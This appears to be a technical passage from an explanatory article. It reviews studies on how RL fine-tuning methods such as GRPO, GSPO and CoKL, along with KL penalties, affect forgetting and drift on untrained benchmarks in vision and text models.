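The table shows this calculation for one run, in which training with GRPO and weight decay raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the path task from 3.5% to 70.8%.

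| $k$ | Benchmark | Before | After | Change | Average of worst $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CountBenchQA (counting objects) | 82.5 | 49.1 | −40.5% | −40.5% |
| 2 | DocVQA (documents) | 68.6 | 59.4 | −13.4% | −26.9% |
| 3 | RealWorldQA (photographs) | 58.4 | 52.5 | −10.1% | −21.3% |
| 4 | CharXiv, describing charts | 60.8 | 57.4 | −5.6% | −17.4% |
| 5 | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48.4 | 48.7 | +0.6% | −13.8% |
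| 6 | CharXiv, reasoning about charts | 28.0 | 28.8 | +2.9% | −11.0% |
| 7 | MathVerse (mathematics) | 37.4 | 42.7 | +14.2% | −7.4% |
| 8 | MathVista (mathematics) | 56.0 | 64.2 | +14.6% | −4.7% |
| 9 | MathVision (mathematics) | 21.1 | 24.3 | +15.2% | −2.5% |
| 10 | MMStar (general questions) | 46.7 | 59.0 | +26.3% | +0.4% |

The average rose by 0.4%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss that the model had lost two fifths of its counting score. The gains are also real, and someone who wanted a better mathematics model might accept the loss in counting.

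Even when a model hasn't changed, noise usually makes at least one of ten scores fall, so a small worst-case drop means little. The 33-point drop in counting is far too large to be noise. It is about six times the sampling error of the difference, if the errors in the two scores are independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained this configuration with three random seeds, and the average counting score was 48.6%.

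The 67% loss after medical training without weight decay was also in counting, but all ten benchmark scores fell in that run. They fell by about 36% on average, so the average would have been enough to reveal the failure. The model still wrote fluent, well-organised reasoning, but it described objects that were not in the image, jumped to answers and stopped checking its work.

Hidden losses were still common. Kumar and colleagues examined 68 runs, using many training methods, that had learned their task reasonably well. In 20 of them, the average change across benchmarks was better than −5%, but the worst benchmark had lost more than 20%. Seven of the ten benchmarks had the worst result in at least one run, so a developer couldn't rely on watching only one.

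The worst drop also varied a lot with the task and the size of the model. These are the figures for GRPO with weight decay:

| Training task | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | −40.5% | −1.2% | −15.0% |
| Medical | −31.4% | −25.0% | −8.1% |
| Puzzles | −24.8% | −25.8% | −28.5% |

The 4-billion-parameter model learned to find paths with almost no loss on any benchmark. Its accuracy on the task rose from 27.6% to 93.4%, and its document score rose by 14 points. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it forgot little because it could already do part of the task, so RL only had to sharpen an existing skill. This explanation fits the argument about familiar tasks, but the evidence for it is weak. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between initial ability above chance and retention was 0.395, below the roughly 0.67 needed for significance at the 5% level with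 nine points. The 8-billion-parameter model started with slightly more ability on paths than the 4-billion-parameter model and still lost 15% on its worst benchmark.

Models other than Qwen3-VL also had losses. After GSPO training on the medical task, the worst drop was 43% for InternVL3.5-1B and 48% for Gemma 4 E2B. With GRPO, the worst drop was 57% for InternVL3.5-1B and 13% for Gemma 4 E2B. Kumar and colleagues used the same learning rate for all these RL runs, so the differences between algorithms may partly reflect how well that rate suited each one.

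### Lost skills and changed habits

A lower score can also come from a change in how the model answers. Kumar and colleagues tested some of their path-trained models on ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can locate a button or other element on a screen. The GSPO model's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 54.1%. The prompt called for a direct answer, but the model had started to reason step by step and reached the test's 256-token limit on 22% of the questions.

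Those unfinished answers could account for almost all of the 22-point loss. The model may still have been able to find the button, and a higher limit might have restored most of its score. Either way, a developer's software that needs a short answer would break.

### Text-only models

Kumar and colleagues found much less forgetting when they repeated the experiment with text-only models. They trained four small models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Phi family, on multiplication, medical terminology or extracting search queries. The largest loss on any held-out benchmark was 7.2%, and average scores changed by at most about one point. Longer training did not increase forgetting in the multiplication run, where the largest drop was 2.4% after 1,920 steps and 0.9% after 5,376.

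This agrees with Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's earlier finding that GRPO barely changed a language model's scores on unrelated benchmarks, but it doesn't show that images cause the larger losses, because the tasks differ in other ways. The multiplication run raised accuracy only from 74% to 80%, whereas the smallest vision model went from 3.5% to 70.8% on paths. The 0.5-billion-parameter text model is a closer comparison, because its score on medical terminology rose from 40% to 80%. Its worst loss was 6.2%, which is small compared with most of the vision losses.

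A suitable task can make text-only models forget. When Kumar and colleagues trained one on multiple-choice questions whose answer was always D, it became strongly biased towards D on MMLU, a general knowledge test. They designed this task to conflict with the model's earlier learning, and an ordinary training set would rarely be so one-sided.

### Changes that leave accuracy alone

Suppose a model's answers to twenty legal questions change, so that ten become wrong and ten become right. Its accuracy is unchanged, but a lawyer who relied on the old answers would notice. Usama and Qadir set out to measure this kind of drift.

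They collected 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science, news and film reviews. They defined a model's decision as the option letter it gives the highest probability. Before training each update, they declared which questions it was supposed to affect, then measured leakage on all the others.

Rounding makes an unchanged model give slightly different results when the questions are batched differently. This alone changed 0.7% of decisions for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, so leakage near those values is not evidence of drift.

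One update trained the model on 2,000 medical exam questions. Another taught it a company rule to file science and technology news under business. The table gives the leakage in per cent. The ranges cover two random seeds for GRPO and LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) and three learning rates for training all the weights.

| Training method | Medical, Qwen | Medical, Llama | News rule, Qwen | News rule, Llama |
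|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, LoRA | 8.4–9.9 | 14.2–15.9 | 16.3–21.8 | 30.5–32.6 |
| Supervised, all weights | 6.1–12.7 | 12.8–24.1 | 15.4–38.3 | 22.7–71.0 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 5.0–7.4 | 10.9–13.8 | 8.6–19.7 | 19.2–27.3 |

GRPO, trained with the usual KL penalty on the training prompts (coefficient 0.04), leaked less than LoRA in all eight matched comparisons. Its leakage was still 7 to 29 times the level that rounding produces. For the news rule, the KL on some of the training prompts must have been large, since the model changed its answer on most science and technology articles. So these runs show that the usual penalty doesn't confine an update to its subject, but we can't infer from them how much leakage there would be at a small KL.

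Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, leaked about as much as supervised training or more. For the medical update, DPO's leakage was 9.0% on Qwen and 17.4% on Llama. For the news rule, it was 34.1% on Qwen.

The news rule also shows how an update generalises. In the supervised training data, business was always option C, and science and technology was always option D. The model learned partly to file articles under business and partly to prefer the letter C. Of the decisions that changed outside news classification, 82–84% moved to C and none moved to D. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% for Llama, and both models still learned the rule.

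In other supervised updates, drift depended heavily on the training data. Teaching Qwen 400 false facts changed 98% of its decisions on unrelated questions, but mixing in 400 true facts reduced that to 12%. Larger models leaked only slightly less. Leakage from the medical update fell from 8.4–9.9% at 7 billion parameters to 6.9–7.5% at 72 billion, and leakage from the news rule did not fall steadily with size. Drift also built up over successive updates. After four updates, Qwen had changed 19% of its decisions outside all the declared subjects, and Llama had changed 41%.

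Some of these changes barely affected accuracy. After the supervised medical update, Qwen changed its decision on 9.9% of the outside questions, but its overall accuracy on the outside questions rose by only 1.1 points. About 4.4% of its decisions went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another. Across the supervised medical and legal updates to both models, 7–13% of outside decisions switched between right and wrong, while accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. These figures come from supervised training, so the balance between gains and losses could be different under RL.

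### Leakage and KL on the same questions

Usama and Qadir also computed the forward KL between the old and new models' probabilities for the option letters on questions outside each update's declared subject. This KL had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage.

We can see why the two should be related by looking at one question. Let $g$ be the gap between the old model's probabilities for its first and second choices. For the second choice to overtake the first, the first must lose probability, the second must gain it, or both, and these changes must add up to at least $g$. The total variation distance is then at least $g/2$, and Pinsker's inequality gives

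$$\mathrm{KL} \ge 2\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{g^2}{2}$$

If the old model preferred A to B by 60% to 40%, the gap is 0.2, and a KL of 0.02 nats could be enough to change that preference. At 95% to 5%, the gap is 0.9, and the KL must be at least 0.405 nats to change it.

Uncertain decisions are therefore much easier to change, and in practice they changed far more often. The medical and legal updates changed 50–60% of the decisions where the old model gave two options almost equal probability, but only 0.1–0.4% of those where its first choice was more than about 3,000 times as probable as its second. Some leakage therefore matters little, because the old model's choice was already close to random.

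The relationship held within each kind of training as well as across different kinds. For methods with at least eight variants, the rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.96, and within each model it was between 0.96 and 1.00. A curve fitted to the data typically predicted leakage to within a factor of 1.4.

Mean KL predicted leakage less precisely when drift was small. Among variants with leakage below 6%, the correlation was 0.74. Variants with a mean KL of 0.01 to 0.03 nats leaked from 1.4% to 5.2%, because the same amount of KL changes more decisions when it falls on uncertain ones. At the same mean KL, GRPO and DPO also changed about 0.6 times as many decisions as supervised training.

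This is good evidence that KL is a useful measure of drift when developers compute it on the questions they care about. To do this, they have to run both models on a sample of questions outside the training prompts, but they don't need correct answers or human judgements.

### Maths training, letters and written answers

In the GRPO runs above, the model answered with a single letter. Usama and Qadir also tried a more typical kind of RL, in which the model writes out solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and gets a reward if the final number is correct. RL with a reward that a program can check is called RLVR.

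The two larger models had low leakage, at 0.8% for Qwen2.5-7B (about the level of rounding) and 2.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. These results are less reassuring because the models had little to learn. They could already solve 86–91% of the problems, and training changed their GSM8K accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 63.8% and gained 8.1 points. Its leakage on multiple-choice questions was only 3.4%. Usama and Qadir then asked it short factual questions outside mathematics and used a language model to judge whether the substance of each written answer had changed. It had changed for 36.3% of the questions, compared with 5.9% when the untrained model answered twice in different batches. For the larger models, the substance changed for 9–12% of the questions, compared with a baseline of about 5%.

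A developer who checked only the multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the drift in the smallest model. However, the judge flagged changed answers whether or not they were correct. A model this small probably can't answer many of the questions correctly, so some of the 36.3% may be cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

Longer responses are even harder to compare. In open-ended chat, regrouping the questions into different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's responses. A small amount of drift from training would therefore be difficult to detect by comparing responses alone.

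### Mathematics and code

RL on other subjects has both helped and harmed mathematics. Kumar and colleagues tested their text-only models on GSM8K without having trained them on it:

| Model | Trained on | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medical terminology | 25.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multiplication | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Medical terminology | 46.1 | 42.8 |
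| Qwen2.5-3B | Search queries | 46.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-tiny-MoE | Search queries | 54.3 | 58.6 |

Training models to extract search queries improved their performance on word problems more than training them on multiplication did. The search-query training may have taught them to follow the expected answer format more reliably. If so, the gain would not mean they had become better at mathematics.

A single training run can raise a model's score on one math benchmark and lower it on another, so testing only one can be misleading about the other. When the 4-billion-parameter vision model learned the medical task using GRPO with weight decay, its MathVista score rose from 61.9% to 71.2%, but its score on MathVision, which uses competition problems, fell from 39.6% to 29.7%.

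Kumar and colleagues tested coding with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model's score rose from 34.2% to 36.0% after it was trained on multiplication, a gain of about three problems. This rules out a collapse in coding ability but little else, since the training was mild and HumanEval is small.

### Other languages

Usama and Qadir tested ten fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen and Llama models, all published by other developers. A version adapted to Russian gave a different answer from its base model on 14.1% of the English questions, at the upper end of the 6–14% range for the ten models. Net accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points for any of the ten, so the Russian model's answers to the English questions had changed noticeably without becoming much better or worse on this test.

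The reverse case, in which training in one language makes a model lose another, can be much more severe. It was for Luo, Lee and colleagues' English-French model after supervised training on English alone. RL on English prompts would probably cause less loss. But a multiple-choice test might miss the loss, because the English-French model could still interpret French for a while after it had stopped writing it.

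### Requests for an unusual answer

Most users accept a model's usual way of answering, and only a few ask it to answer differently. Training on ordinary requests could make the model less responsive to those few. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with questions about cultural values.

Dierking and colleagues trained models on questions that describe an everyday decision and offer two reasonable actions, such as one that puts the group first and one that puts individual choice first. They covered six such contrasts and, for each, trained models to prefer one side or the other. They used supervised training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also used RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. They kept all the questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the remaining questions.

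The models soon chose the trained side by default, as intended. But they also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt described that view and told them to follow it, which they had done well before training. This happened with all three training methods, including on topics kept out of training. When a model failed on a multiple-choice question, it gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt asked for.

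Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models were refusing to follow the instruction or had trouble understanding it. They asked the models which of the two actions expressed a given view, without asking them to adopt it. The models had become worse at this too, and on most of the questions where they failed to follow the instruction, they also failed to match actions to views. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Further training on the matching questions alone restored much of the lost ability.

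The training was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial developers mix many objectives, so losses this large may be uncommon in released models. The experiment is still a clear example of forgetting on requests that could easily be missing from a training set.

Test format also mattered here, but in the opposite way from the maths runs. Dierking and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions, and multiple-choice results deteriorated first. Some models that no longer picked the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, until further training weakened that ability too. In Usama and Qadir's maths runs, the model wrote out its answers during training, and its written answers changed more than its multiple-choice answers. Both results fit the idea that drift is larger on prompts that call for the same kind of response as the training prompts, even when the subject differs.

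RL does not always degrade a model's handling of rare requests. After Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with GRPO, it refused 98.3% of harmful prompts, the same percentage as before training.

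## Whether a stronger penalty on the training prompts protects other tasks

Most of the RL runs that lost skills in these studies had no KL penalty, so an obvious remedy is to add one or raise its coefficient. If the penalty controls drift on other prompts, a larger coefficient should preserve more of the model's other skills without losing too much of the improvement on the trained task. Researchers have tested this several times, with mixed results.

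### Earlier tests

The idea of protecting old skills by holding outputs fixed on new inputs is older than RLHF. In *Learning without Forgetting* (2016), Li and Hoiem taught image classifiers a new task without using images from the old one. Before training, they ran the old network on the new task's images and recorded the probabilities it gave to the old task's labels. They then trained the network on the new labels and penalised it for departing from the recorded probabilities.

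The penalty preserved more of the old skill than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it worked less well when the two tasks were dissimilar. When a network that recognised places was trained to tell bird species apart, its accuracy on places fell by 8.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 3.8 points with the penalty. Training on both sets of images together limited the loss to 1.5 points. Li and Hoiem attribute the remaining loss to the difference between bird photographs and pictures of places.

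The InstructGPT team also tried a stronger KL penalty in RLHF, after RL had lowered their models' scores on SQuAD and DROP, two reading-comprehension benchmarks. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the KL coefficient as high as 2.0, 100 times their default. The two scores never fully recovered, and the large coefficients sharply reduced the reward on validation prompts. Replacing the reference policy with the original GPT-3 gave similar results. Adding pretraining text to the training instead restored the scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

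In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared a wider range of remedies. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to give helpful and harmless answers, mostly by having it generate several responses to each prompt and fine-tuning it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

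One remedy for forgetting penalised the squared difference between the trained and starting models' output probabilities on the training prompts, which is similar to the KL penalty. Separate PPO runs used KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Both kinds of penalty reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights of the models before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between forgetting and reward, and it also needs no extra data.

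Kumar and colleagues found something similar when they trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on paths. Moving the weights 60% of the way from the original model to one trained with GSPO gave a model with 71.5% accuracy on paths, and its largest drop on any benchmark was about 10%. GRPO with a KL penalty reached 75.7% on paths, but its largest drop was 33%.

### A coefficient 25 times larger

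Usama and Qadir ran the most direct recent test. They repeated their GRPO runs with the KL coefficient raised from 0.04 to 1, and measured the intended change and the leakage. In the table, the intended change is in percentage points and the leakage in per cent. For the medical update, the intended change is the gain in accuracy on medical questions. For the news rule, it is the rise in the share of science and technology articles that the model classifies as business.

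| Update, model and seed | Intended change, 0.04 | Intended change, 1 | Leakage, 0.04 | Leakage, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen, first | +1.9 | +1.2 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Medical, Qwen, second | +1.3 | +0.9 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Medical, Llama, first | +1.6 | +1.0 | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Medical, Llama, second | +2.4 | +1.0 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| News rule, Qwen, first | +80.3 | +41.7 | 19.7 | 2.1 |
| News rule, Qwen, second | +78.0 | +80.3 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
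| News rule, Llama, first | +82.7 | +49.6 | 27.3 | 8.3 |
| News rule, Llama, second | +82.7 | +83.1 | 19.2 | 24.4 |

Leakage fell in seven of the eight pairs, so the stronger penalty can reduce drift on prompts it doesn't cover. For the medical update, it cut leakage by 44–64%. The medical gain also shrank in all four pairs, but the gains were so small that the size of the reduction is hard to judge. In similar runs, the uncertainty in the gain was about one point either way.

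The news rule requires a much bigger change, and there the larger coefficient has a clear drawback. With the first seed, leakage fell a lot, but the models learned only 52–60% as much of the rule. With the second seed, the models learned the whole rule, but Qwen's leakage barely fell and Llama's rose. No model trained with the larger coefficient both learned the whole rule and leaked less than 6.8%. A developer who chose a coefficient of 1 couldn't have known which outcome to expect, since only the random seed differed.

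Usama and Qadir also tried a penalty on the training prompts in supervised training. It pulls the new model's answers towards the old model's, most strongly on questions that the old model answered correctly. With a weight of 1, the penalty reduced leakage from the medical update from 9.9% to 5.3% for Qwen and from 15.9% to 4.2% for Llama, with no clear loss of medical accuracy. With the same weight, leakage from the news rule fell from 21.8% to about 4.5% for Qwen and from 30.5% to about 7.5% for Llama, and both models still learned the rule.

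Raising the penalty weight to 10 reduced leakage further but also suppressed the intended update. The intended change under the news rule fell from about 83 points to 2.4 for Qwen and −0.4 for Llama. The medical gain halved for Qwen and almost vanished for Llama. A moderate penalty on the training prompts can therefore remove much of the drift, but a developer can't remove the rest by raising the weight further without losing much of the intended update.

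### The penalty over five tasks in a row

Luo and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on their five tasks with and without a KL penalty on the current task. The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks, in per cent.

| Model and method | Just after learning each task | After all five | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2 billion, GRPO with KL | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
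| 4 billion, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion, GRPO with KL | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. That seems a little harsh, because scores fell about two fifths less with the penalty at both model sizes. The smaller model still finished lower than it did without the penalty, because it had learned 7 points less to begin with. The larger model had learned almost as much as it did without the penalty, so it finished higher.

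Part of the smaller fall may be a side effect of weaker learning, though, because a model that learns less of a task has less to forget. After all five tasks, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 4.4% on paths with the penalty and 17.1% without it, having started at 1.7%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the benefit came from paths, where the penalty raised the final score from 15.3% to 32.7%. On the other four tasks, two gains and two losses almost cancel. Scores on paths varied widely between RL methods in this study, so the 3.7-point advantage depends on a fairly unstable result.

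### The penalty on one task at a time

Kumar and colleagues made the widest comparison, covering three tasks and three model sizes. They tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, all well below the usual 0.04. The table gives the largest relative loss on any of the ten benchmarks.

| Task and model size | GRPO, no weight decay | GRPO, weight decay | GRPO with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, 2 billion | −15.2%* | −40.5% | −33.2% |
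| Paths, 4 billion | −27.3% | −1.2% | −6.3% |
| Paths, 8 billion | −18.6% | −15.0% | −14.2% |
| Medical, 2 billion | −67.4% | −31.4% | −36.0% |
| Medical, 4 billion | −14.5% | −25.0% | −16.8% |
| Medical, 8 billion | −21.8% | −8.1% | −7.6% |
| Puzzles, 2 billion | −26.9% | −24.8% | −28.4% |
| Puzzles, 4 billion | −50.2%* | −25.8% | −7.8% |
| Puzzles, 8 billion | −28.2% | −28.5% | −9.6% |

The asterisks mark two runs that learned their task much less well than the others. Averaged over the nine rows, the worst loss was 30% without weight decay, 22% with it and 18% with the KL penalty. On the trained task, the penalised runs beat the weight-decay runs in all nine rows and the runs without weight decay in eight. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because Kumar and colleagues tried more settings for the penalised runs, searching over the KL coefficient as well as the learning rate.

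The losses differed by model size, which the average doesn't show. The penalised runs lost at most 17% on any benchmark at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but 28% to 36% on every task at 2 billion.

The penalty also changed which skills suffered. With the KL penalty, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on paths scored 69.0% on counting, compared with 49.1% with weight decay alone, but its score on documents was 45.8%, compared with 59.4%. A developer who tested only counting would therefore have thought that the penalty was working. The worst loss was also 33% when averaged over three seeds, so one unlucky run does not explain it.

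The contrast is even larger in other model families. With the penalty, GRPO's worst loss after medical training fell from 56.6% to 25.6% on InternVL3.5-1B but rose from 13.4% to 52.7% on Gemma 4 E2B. These are single runs at one learning rate, so chance could explain some of the difference, but they still show that adding the penalty doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

### Why the results vary

The KL penalty discourages change on the training prompts, which is where the developer wants the model to change. In the earlier example of a prompt that the reference policy gets right 5% of the time, raising the coefficient from 0.25 to 1 lowers the optimal policy's accuracy from 74% to 12.5%. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, so its results don't match these figures exactly, but a stronger penalty still limits what the model learns. This conflict is worst for updates like the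 news rule, which requires the model to reverse answers it was sure of.

On other prompts, the penalty acts only through the shared weights. In the two-feature policy with (1, 0) training prompts, if "yes" earns a reward of 1, the reward minus the penalty is highest at

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

A $\beta$ of 5 gives the earlier update, with $w_1$ at 0.2. Doubling $\beta$ halves $w_1$, which lowers the probability of yes from 55% to 52.5% on the training prompts and from 73% to 62% on the (5, 1) prompts. The KL falls to about a quarter of its earlier value on both kinds of prompt. The stronger penalty protects the (5, 1) prompts, but only by halving what the policy learns, and the KL on them is still about 25 times the KL on the training prompts. The first seed of the news rule gives a similar result.

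The penalty is also the same for two updates that have the same effect on the training prompts. In the earlier comparison of plain gradient steps with Adam, the KL on the training prompts was almost the same, but the KL on the other prompts was 10,000 times as large with Adam. Which kind of update a run makes depends on the optimiser, the starting weights and the order of the data, and raising $\beta$ does little to favour the one that changes the other prompts less.

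This may be why adding a penalty sometimes increased the damage. The penalty contributes its own gradient at every step, so the weights change differently during training. Runs with and without the penalty can therefore end up giving similar answers on the training prompts but different answers on other tasks. Nobody has traced the weights of the Gemma or Llama runs to check this.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found a link between KL and forgetting in language models trained without a penalty. For the same reason, this link may not hold when training deliberately lowers the KL.

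### The case for keeping the penalty

A developer often has no data for the skills that might be lost, and may not know which skills those are. The KL penalty needs no extra prompts or labels, and standard RL software already includes it. It reduced leakage in seven of Usama and Qadir's eight pairs, shrank the fall in accuracy at both of Luo and colleagues' model sizes, and lowered the average worst loss in Kumar and colleagues' nine comparisons. Small coefficients didn't noticeably hurt learning in Kumar and colleagues' study. On this evidence, a modest penalty is a reasonable default.

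The penalty takes computing time because the reference policy has to process every response. Kumar and colleagues measured 37% more time per step for GRPO with the penalty than for GSPO without one. The penalty may also bring no benefit when a model would forget little without it, as in most of Chen and colleagues' text-only runs.

The bigger problem is that these failures are hard to notice without testing other tasks. In one run with the penalty, the model reached 99.2% accuracy on the task it was trained on but lost 36% on another benchmark.

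### Penalising changes only among correct answers

One response to the conflict with learning is to penalise fewer kinds of change. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method called CoKL, which needs a program that can mark each response right or wrong. Let $a_{\text{ref}}$ and $a$ be the probabilities that the reference policy and the trained policy answer a prompt correctly. A plus sign marks a policy's distribution over its correct responses alone, and a minus sign its distribution over its wrong ones. The forward KL is then the sum of three terms:

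$$\mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,a) \;+\; a_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+}) \;+\; (1-a_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-}\,\|\,\pi^{-})$$

The first term penalises any change in accuracy, including an improvement. The last term penalises changes in how the policy spreads probability over its wrong answers, and that spread does not need preserving. CoKL drops both terms and penalises only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\,\|\,\pi^{+})$, the change in the relative probabilities of correct answers.

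In the even-digit example, both trained policies were right 99% of the time, but only the first kept the even labels equally likely, as they were under the reference policy. The full forward KL was 0.43 nats for the first policy and 2.09 for the second. CoKL's penalty is zero for the first and 2.07 for the second, so the first policy can improve its accuracy without being penalized.

The paper proves that if the objective is accuracy minus the CoKL penalty, then for any coefficient the best policy is always correct and keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct answers. With the full KL in either direction, the best policy still makes some mistakes whenever the reference policy does. The paper also reports that CoKL balances learning and retention better than existing penalties when a model is trained on successive tasks.

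However, CoKL also uses a separate set of regularisation prompts. Before training, the reference policy answers these prompts, and the method stores the correct responses. Each training step then draws one batch from the new task and another from this store. If the store includes prompts from older tasks, some of the benefit may come from the choice of prompts, so the fairest comparison would be a full KL penalty on those same prompts.

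CoKL can also fail to penalize forgetting on an old task. If accuracy falls from 90% to 20% but the correct answers keep the same proportions relative to one another, the penalty on that task is zero.

The method has a partial safeguard. When none of the policy's sampled responses to a stored prompt is correct, the loss reduces to imitating the reference policy's correct answers, which pushes accuracy back up. But with eight responses per prompt, a policy that is right 20% of the time gets all eight wrong only 17% of the time, while one that is right 5% of the time gets all eight wrong 66% of the time. So the safeguard doesn't take effect often until the policy has lost most of its skill at the task.

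### Dropping the penalty

Some newer algorithms have no KL term. Luo and colleagues write that GSPO and DAPO, a 2025 successor to GRPO, omit it so that models can learn more. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five tasks in sequence, it learned more with GSPO than with GRPO and a KL penalty. It also forgot more, falling by 14.1 points instead of 6.5, but still finished ahead, at 55.9% compared with 52.2%. GSPO differs from GRPO in other ways too, so we can't credit the whole gain to the missing penalty.

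A high final score on the trained tasks is a poor guide to how the model performs on other tasks. When Kumar and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on medical images, GSPO and GRPO with a penalty both reached 99.7% on the task. The largest drop on any other benchmark was 53% for GSPO and 7.6% for GRPO.

Models trained without the penalty can even forget parts of the subject they are learning. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, ran GRPO without a KL term on logic puzzles, mathematics and coding, and saved the responses that scored above average. They then used supervised learning to train fresh copies of the starting models on these responses, either in the order RL produced them or in random order.

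The copies that followed the original order forgot more in all six combinations of model and subject. On coding, Llama-3.2-3B ended an average of 12.4 points below its best success rate on each prompt with the original order, compared with 4.3 points with a random order. The set of training prompts stayed fixed, but the prompts the RL policy could learn from changed, because a prompt that it always got right or always got wrong gave no signal.

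A KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing this kind of forgetting. It might help the policy keep skills that the reference policy already had, but it works against keeping skills learned since, because the reference policy never had them. Shen and colleagues instead trained the model again on its own earlier successes, which reduced forgetting in all six combinations.
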